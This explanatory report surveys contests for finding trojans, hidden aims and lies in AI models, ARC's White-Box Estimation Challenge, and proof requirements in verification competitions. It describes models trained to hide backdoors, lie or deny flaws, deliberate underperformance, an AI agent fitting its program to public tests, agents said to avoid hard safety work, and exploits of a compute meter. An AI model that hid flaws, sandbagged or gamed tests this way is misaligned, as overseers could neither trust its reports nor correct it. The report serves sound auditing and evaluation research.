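The 2023 challenge moved to language models. The organisers trained 1,000 trojans into each of two models, with ten triggers for each of 100 harmful outputs. One innocent-looking trigger was a sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap, which the model continued with a command that would damage a computer. Entrants received all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20 of them and the original model without the trojans. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger.

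*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two halves of the score. The first measures how closely the model's output, given the entrant's trigger, matches the harmful one. The second, called recall, is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the entrant's closest guess, measured by BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation.

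The winning team on the smaller model scored 98.7% on forcing harmful outputs and 16.7% on recall of the planted triggers, for an overall score of 57.7%. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers get about 14% to 17% on recall because some words match by luck. An entrant who forced every harmful output but knew nothing about the planted triggers would therefore have scored about (100 + 14) ÷ 2 = 57% overall. The winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that nobody found the intended trojans.

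One search method changed a trigger word by word to make the harmful output more likely. When the search started from the planted triggers, it found a trigger that did this better about two thirds of the time, so this kind of search will usually move away from the right answer even if it begins there. In the practice models, which the organisers had trained less carefully, it moved away almost 95% of the time.

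Whether the entrants failed depends on what the detection is for. They found almost nothing that would help someone investigating a sabotaged model learn what the attacker did. But they showed that many inputs can make the model produce the harmful command, which matters to someone deciding whether to use it. Half of the score gave no credit for those extra triggers, although they were real flaws.

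The contest did improve the search for triggers. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time needed to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning the settings of an existing method. They also made the search much more effective by concentrating on the word in the output that the model was least likely to produce. The same kind of search can break the safety training of ordinary chat models, and the team came fourth in a parallel contest on one such model. They also found that starting from a known trigger for an unrelated output made the search much faster, sometimes reducing it to between one and three steps. They could not explain this, but it might be an artefact of planting 1,000 trojans in the same model, which a real attacker has little reason to do.

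*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the challenge and questions whether methods that recover triggers so poorly are suitable for auditing. Real auditors would have even less information, because they would not know the harmful outputs in advance.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to build tools that help people understand trojans, which are flaws planted in a network and set off by a trigger. Crowdworkers tried to identify each trigger from what the tools produced. The contest used a benchmark from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which has 12 trojans in a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Some triggers are small patches, some are visual styles, and some are ordinary objects. For example, the network labels a picture containing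 a fork as "cicada". The benchmark's designers blurred the edges of the patches so that the network would not just learn to react to sharp edges. Planting the trojans still lowered the network's accuracy on normal pictures by 2.9 percentage points. The entries set a new record on the benchmark, but Casper and colleagues report that it is still difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

### Auditing games

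In an auditing game, a team receives a model and has to work out what is wrong with it, without a list of harmful outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games from 2025. In one, by Marks and others, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of reward hacking. In the other, by Taylor and others, some models deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and black-box access was not enough to identify them. These games are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

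AuditBench replaces the human team with an AI agent, which can start each audit afresh. It has 56 models to audit, made by combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess to them. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. One planting method uses 3,000 example conversations in which the model shows the behaviour, mixed with ordinary conversations. The other uses 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour.

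The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the target and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges that any one of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the success rates over all targets:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
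| Chat, plus continuing raw text from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the target write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

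The three best tools are black-box methods in which a second model writes a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same three tools did no better than chat alone, largely because the agent used them badly. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

White-box tools sometimes helped. On one version of a model that was sceptical about laws on AI, the agent found the scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. But it did better with two of the black-box tools, finding the behaviour in 15 runs with each. Pushing a model towards honesty was counterproductive because the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

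Success on flaws planted one way did not carry over well to flaws planted another way. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of targets, which had learned their flaws from documents. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned them from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools made the agent worse, and none improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

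The winning tool owes part of its lead to how the flaws were planted. Continuing raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents, as expected, because they had been trained to continue documents about the flaw. Having the target model write the user's messages benefited similarly. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote messages from users who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such users. If a flaw arises without being planted, there may be no such training examples for the model to reproduce.

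The tools may also have suited the easier targets better, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 models that all had the weaker training against confessing. The scoring is lenient about false alarms, since an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. But an agent gets no credit for finding quirks that come from the underlying model, Llama 3.3.

### Does the model believe its lie?

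In a lie-detection contest, the hardest step is checking that the planted flaw is there. Researchers in this field usually define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Training a model to say that the sky is green doesn't guarantee that it is lying, because it may come to believe the claim or may repeat it by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

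The three AISI researchers then trained 13 models of their own and looked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. One model believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, so the belief also affects its behavior in a situation it wasn't trained on.

Detectors that had worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. For three detectors that use activations or output probabilities, the median fell from 81–85% to 50–65%, where 50% is chance. A language model that read the tested model's reasoning scored 82%, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning, which favoured this detector.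 Any check of this kind has the same drawback, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. A contest can therefore include only lies that somebody already knows how to detect in some setting.

### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in the summer of 2026, separated the people who made the lies from the people who had to detect them. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026) offered each dataset team up to $25,000, plus computing costs, to produce new kinds of lies and keep them private until the contest ended. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine teams built datasets, and the organisers rank detectors by their average AUROC over hidden test sets to award shares of $50,000. Schmidt Sciences, which funded the contest, explains in *AI Interpretability* that the roles are separated because detectors have to reveal deceptive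 behaviour that their builders did not know about in advance.

One question was how much white-box access adds. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that led both leaderboards for most of the contest, reports these AUROC scores on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged here over three families of models:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' black-box judge | 96.1% | 55.6% |
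| Organisers' best white-box probe | 74.6% | 54.3% |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 96.6% | 88.5% |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 98.7% | 90.3% |

Iris was too easy to be much use, since the organisers' own judge had nearly solved it before anyone entered. Over both sets, white-box access added about two points to EleutherAI's score and about the same to that of SAIN, a Groningen team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day with roughly 95% and 97%. EleutherAI wrote its account before the organisers announced the final placements on the hidden test data, so these figures measure only how the leading detectors did on sets that 19 teams had been tuning to for a month.

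EleutherAI's black-box detector mostly checks facts. A small language model answers the question itself, lists the claims in the tested model's answer, and judges whether any are false or misleading. This works if the tested model lies about common knowledge, as one model in the development data did when it called Somalia a delicious type of pasta.

In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI's researchers tested how well judges could detect lies without evidence of lying. They took 60 trivia questions that a model could reliably answer and 60 that it reliably got wrong, and attached the same reply to all of them: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was false for the first 60 and true for the rest, but the judges couldn't tell which from its wording. Three judges still scored between 66% and 76%, apparently by relying on whether they knew the answer themselves, which is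 a good guide to what a similar model knows. This method would not help them detect a lie about the model's own aims.

EleutherAI tested five probes, which look for a pattern in a model's activations. Each worked very well on some datasets but gave lies lower suspicion scores than honest answers on at least one other. EleutherAI also complains that the teams had no contact with each other, and says it learned more from one conversation with SAIN after the contest than in the previous two weeks.

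### Flaws that arise by themselves

The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* uses naturally occurring flaws instead of planted ones. The language models come from teams' entries to a mathematics contest, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, and participants try to identify which of them solve a given problem robustly. For each problem, the organisers choose a highly ranked model that passes all their robustness checks and another that they caught relying on a spurious pattern when they changed the problem. A model that passes the checks could still have flaws. A detector could also do well by learning to recognise particular models, if the same ones tend to be robust on many problems. Submissions closed on 25 October 2026 and the workshop is on 11 December. No results were public by early December.

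Some evidence suggests that skill at finding planted flaws carries over to natural ones. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop trojans without an attacker, for example by associating cows with grass, and that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix such flaws. The unplanted triggers of 2023 also support this, though they occurred in models that someone had trained to produce those outputs. All these flaws link a particular input to a wrong output, and a hidden aim that affects a model's behaviour in many situations could be quite different.

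The evidence is less encouraging for hidden aims and lies. The tools in AuditBench did not carry over reliably from one way of planting flaws to another, and most lie detectors did not carry over from instructed lies to trained ones. Both groups of researchers also doubt that their models resemble models with natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural flaw may be more spread out and so harder to find. A capable model with a hidden aim might also recognise the audit as a test, and few of these contests allow for that.

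The most direct way to check whether results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones would be to run the same tools on both and see whether the same tools do best. The natural flaws could be defects that developers have found in their own models by other means and not yet published, as laboratories hold back protein structures for the CASP prediction competition. They should be unpublished because an AI auditor's training data may include descriptions of any defect that is already public.

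Such a test would need many flaws. Suppose one tool finds 58% of them and another finds 35.5%, the rates for the best tool and plain chat in AuditBench. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 73 separate flaws for each tool, or perhaps fewer if both tools worked on the same ones. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours. The test would also leave out any natural flaw that nobody has found yet.

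## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights: a contest entered with AI help

Contests with planted flaws can only test for flaws somebody already knows about. The Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit unrelated to ARC Prize and the Arc Institute) hopes to calculate from a model's weights how often it will fail, even in ways nobody has seen. In 2026 it turned the simplest version of that calculation into a contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with more than $150,000 in prizes. Entrants could use any AI help, and nearly all who later described their methods had relied on it heavily.

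### From random networks to rare failures

Testers usually measure how often a model fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. That takes too long if failures are rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* points out that a capable model may also recognise the traps testers set. A reliable estimate from the model's weights would avoid both problems.

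Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how this might eventually work. Software would record the structure a model picks up during training. An estimator would use that record and a description of the inputs the model will meet to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability, without needing an example of the failure.

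Doing this well is hard even for tiny trained networks, so the group began with untrained networks that have random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and extending the method to trained networks is the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. A good result in the contest is therefore only indirect evidence for the safety plan, especially since random networks have no hidden aims.

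The plan is based on the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that every calculation that starts from a random input has a *mechanistic* estimator that predicts its average output at least as well as random sampling does. Mechanistic estimators work from the structure of a calculation instead of from samples. The organisers allowed sampling in the contest but strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid it.

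### The task

In Phase 1, the first round with prizes, each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. This cut-off is called ReLU. In symbols, layer *l* computes

h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where W⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's table of random weights. The input h⁽⁰⁾ consists of 256 independent random numbers from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. An entrant's program receives the weights and has to estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer. The organisers get their reference answers by running each network on a huge random sample, which entrants inferred to be about a billion inputs.

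White-box methods can calculate the first layer's averages exactly. A weighted sum of normal variables is itself normal, so if it has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is σ ÷ √(2π), or about 0.4σ. From the second layer on, the sums are no longer exactly normal. But each one adds up 256 contributions and is therefore nearly normal, so a program can treat it as normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ and use the formula

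average of ReLU(z) = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The program must also track how the neurons vary together, because that affects σ in the next layer. The organisers' own method also tracks third cumulants, which describe how lopsided the distributions are. Hilton reports that this approach beats sampling on wide networks without running the network. The approximation is better for wider layers because each sum has more terms, but errors can build up with each extra layer.

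### Why extra samples don't improve the score

Each program has a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per network in Phase 1. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with the Alignment Research Center, counts them with a purpose-built program called flopscope. One run of the network takes about 2 × 256² × 32 = 4.2 million operations, so plain random sampling can afford about 65,000 runs. The score combines accuracy with cost, and lower is better:

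score = mean squared error × max(0.1, *C* ÷ *B*)

*C* is the computation used and *B* is the budget. An earlier version of the rules had 0.5 in place of 0.1.

Suppose a program takes the average of *n* random runs, each costing *c*. If *V* is the variance of a single run's output, the error of the average is *V* ÷ *n*, and the cost is *cn*. As long as the program uses at least a tenth of the budget,

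score = (*V* ÷ *n*) × (*cn* ÷ *B*) = *Vc* ÷ *B*

The number of runs cancels out. With the value *V* ≈ 0.0405 that one entrant measured, the formula gives these results (errors and scores from here on are in units of 10⁻⁷):

| Runs | Error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 6.75 | 93% | 6.2 |
| 30,000 | 13.5 | 46% | 6.2 |
| 7,500 | 54 | 12% | 6.2 |
| 750 | 540 | 1%, counted as 10% | 54 |

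The organisers' plain sampler scored 6.47, close to the prediction. The only ways to improve on it are to choose the inputs better, which lowers the error for a given number of runs, or to use less compute per run.

Part of an approximate method's error, *b*², doesn't shrink with more samples. Its score is *Vc* ÷ *B* + *b*² × *cn* ÷ *B*, which gets worse as *n* grows, so it should use only 10% of the budget, the floor below which using less earns no further reward. The floor also limits how much a white-box method can gain from using little compute, because a method that needs a thousandth of the budget gets no more credit for it than one that needs a tenth.

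### What led Phase 1

In the warm-up round, on eight-layer networks, the best entries apparently combined variants of the organisers' white-box method with learned corrections. With 32 layers, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

The details come from the entrants themselves. The fullest account is *A technique census of Phase 1*, which the entrant jamesrahenry compiled in August 2026 with AI help from other entrants' write-ups. It covers only what people chose to publish. One participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had scored better than their own, nearly all without any public description. These are the gains that the census lists for changes to plain sampling:

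| Change | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 64, which halves the charge | 2.00× |
| Placing inputs on a regular lattice, with a random shift | 1.73× |
| Calculating part of the first layer's effect exactly | 1.055× |
| Adjusting the sample to have exactly the right mean and spread | 1.05× |
| Pairing each input with its mirror image | 1.007–1.05× |

The largest gain comes from the contest's rules for counting the compute each operation uses, and has nothing to do with how networks behave. The gains don't simply multiply, because some of them remove the same error.

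Several teams went further by replacing random inputs with a fixed set of directions. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles every output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and average only over directions. The teams used 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each, making 66,048 directions spread very evenly. One entrant offered a proof that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no other fixed set of that size can do more than 0.0233% better unless some directions count negatively in the average.

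skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a score of 1.55 with this method, 4.2 times better than the organisers' sampler. The error was 2.42, so about 2.7 of that factor comes from better accuracy and the remaining 1.6 from using only 64% of the budget. Running the network on all 66,048 directions in the ordinary way would have cost slightly more than the whole budget. The method fits because it multiplies matrices with a scheme that needs fewer operations. Even so, skye_nygaard was only 47th when posting *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling*, a plain-language account of the entry.

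Other teams made sampling more efficient by finding neurons that are almost always off and leaving them out. This is partly a white-box technique because it uses the weights and the network's internal activity, but it still relies on sampling. Some methods in the contest are therefore neither purely white-box nor purely black-box.

### Two scores without an explanation

For a while, two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had scores of about 0.001 and 0.015, roughly 1,600 and 100 times better than skye_nygaard's. The organisers removed both at the final public recount, and one of the two entrants reappeared in the middle of the table with 1.34. The consolidated edition of *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes the entries as "removed, not explained". Nothing public shows whether they exploited the meter, the reference answers or something else.

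The meter had at least one serious fault. For one kind of large matrix operation, it counted the multiplications but not the additions, which roughly doubled the budget of anyone who used that operation. The entrant who found the fault reported it, declared their own entry invalid and did not submit it for the prizes, although it stood 11th on the public leaderboard. Another entrant had audited the meter and found nothing wrong because they checked only smaller operations. The organisers had warned at the start that the meter was "definitely hackable".

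The removals also weaken a conclusion that some entrants had drawn about white-box methods. The entrant trim_qewas replaced the internal estimates in one such method with the true values, which shows the best score that better estimates of those quantities could achieve. With the true mean of every neuron and the true covariance of every pair, the method would have scored 0.55. With each neuron's third and fourth moments as well, it would have scored 0.08, and trim_qewas concluded that no method of this type could reach the top. But the leading entry in that comparison was one of the two that the organisers removed, and the entry that led afterwards scored 0.18. Perfect information about these moments would therefore have been enough to win, though nobody knows how to get it within the budget.

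The new leading entry had an error of 0.36, about a fifth that of the best fixed-direction entries, and its author has not explained how it works. It might use a different set of directions for each network or give some directions negative weight, neither of which is covered by the proof about fixed sets.

### A better white-box method that still lost

The most promising white-box entry that anyone has described came from Team Puffi. The obvious way to improve on the organisers' method is to track fourth cumulants as well as third, but a complete table of these for 256 neurons has more than four billion entries. Team Puffi's method uses an idea from cosmology to approximate the table at each layer from at most four patterns. By the team's measurements on 30 new networks, this cut the organisers' third-order error by 77%. It also beat a more complete fourth-order method by 48% with about a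 two-hundredth of the computation.

On the same 30 networks, the error was still 7.94 times that of the fixed-direction sampling rule. Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, admit that "we do not do great with this submission" and report a far better score for a second entry that mixes sampling with white-box corrections. The public results compare as follows:

| Method | Error | Score |
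|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, white-box | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Fixed directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.4 | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, mixed | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| Leader after the recount | 0.36 | 0.18 |

A reader of the leaderboard would have no reason to look at the white-box entry, although it is closest to the organisers' purpose. Similarly, in the 2005 desert race, the team with the most influential sensor came twelfth.

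How much this counts against the organisers' bet depends partly on the shape of the networks. In an experiment reported in the consolidated census, jamesrahenry compared a simple white-box method with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths. The white-box method did better on shallow networks and worse on deep ones, and the depth at which sampling overtook it rose from less than 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At Phase 1's dimensions the two were about equal, with an error ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). The leading entries used much better sampling methods, so matching plain sampling was not enough to compete.

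The bet is also about the best possible method, while Phase 1 shows only what entrants found in a couple of months. For sampling, they could draw on decades of theory. The result is weak evidence against the bet in general and stronger evidence that current white-box methods don't work well on deep networks. The organisers had said the same before the contest. At a town hall in July, they still expected white-box methods to overtake more refined sampling methods in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026).

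### Changes for Phase 2

The organisers responded to Phase 1 by changing the networks, the rules on computation and the number of attempts. When they launched Phase 1, they had already announced larger prizes for Phase 2, including one for ideas that the Alignment Research Center judges itself:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations | 2.2 × 10¹² operations |
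| Computation outside flopscope | Charged by time | Prohibited |
| Submissions per team per day | 50 | 10 |
| First prize for the score | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Judged prize for ideas | $10,000 | $20,000 |

AIcrowd explains that the wider, shallower shape should make white-box methods more competitive. The budget still allows about 65,000 plain runs, although a member of Team Puffi, who doubted that Phase 1's scoring helped with the real problem, had suggested allowing fewer. Choosing a shape that favours the hoped-for approach is reasonable if the aim is to develop that approach. But a win on one shape is little evidence about the other, whether it is sampling's success on the deep, narrow networks of Phase 1 or a white-box victory on the wide ones of Phase 2.

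The ban on computation outside flopscope closes a large loophole. In Phase 1, a program could call any other software, and the time this took was converted to compute at a fixed rate and added to the program's total. Entrants therefore had a reason to study the conversion rate. One entrant found that time outside flopscope made up 0.4% of a program's running time but 12% of its compute total. In Phase 2, entrants may use ordinary Python only for bookkeeping, with a limit of 0.4 seconds per network, and automatic checks and human reviewers look for violations.

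Cutting the number of submissions reduces how much entrants can learn about the public test. At 50 a day, a team could have made more than 2,000 submissions in six weeks, all scored on the same 50 public networks. These networks were unusually easy. When an entrant repeatedly drew networks at random from the larger published collection, only 0.19% of the draws were as easy as the public set. To decide the prizes, the organisers run one final entry from each team, chosen by that team, on new networks, which removes most of the benefit of tuning to the public set.

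The judged prize is meant to reward qualities that the score misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic ideas over finely tuned constants, performance optimisation and AI-written code that nobody can decipher. But the judges plan to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, so a good idea with a poor score could still go unread.

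Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. An entrant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but neither phase had public final results by early December. It is therefore unknown whether white-box methods won on the wider networks, whether the unexplained leader of Phase 1 did equally well on new networks, and which ideas the judges preferred.

### What AI help changed

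As with the AI-evolved SAT solvers of 2025, an AI agent in this contest can test its own changes, so one person can try far more ideas than before. One entrant published a list of 69 failed approaches, with the measurements that ruled them out. Researchers rarely publish this many negative results, and later entrants can avoid repeating them. Another entrant tested 54 families of methods, and a third made 332 submissions. andrei_bulzan, who wrote an 82-page report, described using "billions of tokens" of AI output without personally editing a line of code.

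Much of the search was wasteful. The entrant keenanpepper, who named the model Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, ran about ninety experiments on a learned component for tracking how neurons vary together. After submitting the program, keenanpepper found that the component used 61% of the computation and had almost no effect on the predictions. Deleting it would have improved the score from 19.5 to 15.0. People also build useless components, but they may notice sooner if they write and run the code themselves.

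AI agents also tuned programs to the public test, even though honest testing is unusually easy in this contest. Anyone can generate new random networks, and keenanpepper had published 500,000 with reference answers. During the warm-up round, one entrant's GPT-5.5 agent fitted its program to the public cases. The entrant became suspicious of a sudden improvement and asked a different model to check the work, which uncovered the cause. People did much the same. According to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, a non-technical account of Phase 1, a fair number of entrants worked only on the 50 public networks. Another team tried removing inactive neurons more and less aggressively, and some settings that had looked better in development did worse on 24 new networks.

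Understanding the results became a bottleneck. An AIcrowd organiser, commenting on andrei_bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, wrote that many write-ups were written mainly by language models and that most would have benefited from a few more hours of human attention. Team Puffi complained of "research debt", meaning that AI output had piled up faster than they could absorb it. This matters more here than in a contest that only needs a working program, because the organisers want ideas they can extend to trained networks, and a program that nobody understands offers few. They said in advance that they were unsure whether they would learn anything general from entries written mostly by AI.

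It is less clear whether AI help made the entries more alike. At least four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, and andrei_bulzan suspects that AI models led people to similar designs. Another explanation is that, as the proof suggests, the set is close to the best of its kind, so capable teams would have found it without AI help. Entrants also read each other's write-ups, and at least two late entries openly reused another team's method for sorting neurons.

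AI systems can contribute to the same research without a leaderboard. With *n* samples, sampling has a squared error of *V* ÷ *n*, so its cumulative error over all *n*, *V* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), is infinite. The Alignment Research Center had conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better, meaning that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the cumulative error finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found estimators that do so for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But in December 2026 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the conjecture. The original principle, that mechanistic estimators can at least match sampling, is still open. A counterexample is useful however the model found it, because mathematicians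 can check it and then stop trying to prove something false.

### AI agents working on alignment against a score

In the White-Box Challenge, people chose the direction and agents did much of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents more independence in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten known failures, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used scores on several safety benchmarks to decide what to try next. It also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

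The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raises a model from 60% to 90% on a benchmark, for example, closes three quarters of the gap to 100%. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat theirs, and starting the agents from the humans' ideas didn't improve the results. The time limit probably accounts for some of the difference, because a person has little chance to learn from failures in eight hours if every training run takes half an hour.

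Chen and colleagues also checked for overfitting. The best methods still worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer than most safety benchmarks provide, but it can't rule out a weakness that all the tests share, such as a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test. The experiment is also limited to failures that benchmarks already measure, as the paper's title indicates. The agents did not have to decide what counts as deception, and a benchmark score can't settle that question.

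An agent's results also depend on whether it tries. In the White-Box Challenge, Team Puffi complained that new models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sometimes tried to avoid hard work. The team did not know why, though ordinary unreliability could explain it.

Contest organisers can't tell from an AI entrant's low score whether the problem is hard or the agent is holding back. They might conclude that a promising approach doesn't work when the agents that tried it made little effort. If they suspect that agents make less effort on safety research than on other work, they can give the agents the same tasks with and without a mention of safety. Suppose an agent would complete 16% of the graded items under one description and 10% under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 490 independent graded items under each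 description.

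## Competitions in verification, where answers can be checked

The White-Box Challenge asked entrants to estimate a network's average behaviour, whereas a verification tool tries to prove that a program or network has a stated property for every input in a specified set. For a program, the property might be that it never writes outside its own memory. For a network that recognises road signs, it might be that changing any pixels in a particular picture of a stop sign by up to 1% never makes the network misread it. The tool returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

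If a tool wrongly answers "violated", an engineer wastes time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If it answers "unknown", the engineer can still test further or add a safeguard. A wrong answer of "holds" is worse than either, because people who trust the proof stop looking for the fault. Researchers call a tool *sound* if it never reports a false claim as proved.

When a verification tool reports that a property is violated, it can give a counterexample, an input that anyone can run. A report that the property holds covers all inputs, so checking it requires a *certificate*, which is extra output, such as a proof, that an independent program can use to check the answer.

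### Proofs in SAT solving

Anyone can check a SAT solver's "satisfiable" answer by plugging in the solution, but without a proof, a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer is detected only if another solver finds a solution. *SAT Competition 2018* (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, 2019) reports that the competition required proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas in 2013 and in the main track from 2014.

For most solvers, writing a proof is easy. The solver records each clause it learns and each one it deletes. In the meeting example, the solver learned the clause "Bob stays away", so the proof has two lines, that clause and then a contradiction. A checker goes through them in order:

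1. It assumes the opposite of the first line, that Bob comes. Two clauses then contradict each other, so the checker accepts "Bob stays away" and adds it to the formula.
2. With Bob away, the other clauses force him to come, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The checker doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than a solver. The standard proof format allows some steps that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. In the competition, one program checks and trims the proof, and a second, formally verified program checks the result. Checking can take longer than solving. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit of 45,000 seconds for checking a proof, nine times the limit for solving the formula.

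A case from 2013 shows why proofs were needed. A solver called BreakIDGlucose won a track that combined satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. A bug in how it read the input, discovered after the event, had made it immediately declare eight hard formulas unsatisfiable. All eight answers were correct, so comparing them with other solvers' answers could not have exposed the bug. With the bug fixed, the solver could no longer solve those formulas.

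Errors remained common after that, but the organisers now caught them. In 2020 they moved four of the 64 entries out of the main track for invalid proofs and disqualified six for "solutions" that did not satisfy the formula. There is little sign that requiring proofs held back good solvers. In 2018 the best entries in a track that required no proofs did worse than the main-track solvers on the same formulas. Parallel solvers were still exempt from the requirement in 2020 because nobody had an efficient way to record their proofs.

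### When a guess pays

Competitions without complete certificates rely on penalties instead. Suppose a correct answer earns *r* points, a wrong one costs *c*, and "unknown" scores zero. A tool that is right with probability *p* can expect

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*c*

points from answering. This is positive only if

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *r*)

These are the rules of the main competitions for software (SV-COMP) and neural networks (VNN-COMP) in 2026:

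| Answer | Reward *r* | Penalty *c* | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP, "holds" | 2 | 32 | 94.1% |
| SV-COMP, "violated" | 1 | 16 | 94.1% |
| VNN-COMP, either answer | 10 | 150 | 93.75% |

With a threshold of 94%, a developer gains points by including a shortcut that is wrong one time in 20. To reward only shortcuts that are wrong less than once in 1,000 times, SV-COMP would have to deduct 1,998 points for each wrong "holds". A single bug could then cancel out a year's work. Requiring proofs avoids this dilemma because an answer without a valid proof earns nothing.

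The formula also assumes that the organisers catch every wrong answer. If they catch only a share *q* and pay the reward for the rest, the break-even confidence falls to

1 − *r* ÷ (*q*(*c* + *r*))

Under VNN-COMP's rules, if the organisers catch half of the wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score when the guess is more than 87.5% likely to be right. If they catch a quarter, the threshold is 75%, and if they catch fewer than one in 16, guessing always raises the expected score.

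### SV-COMP and ordinary software

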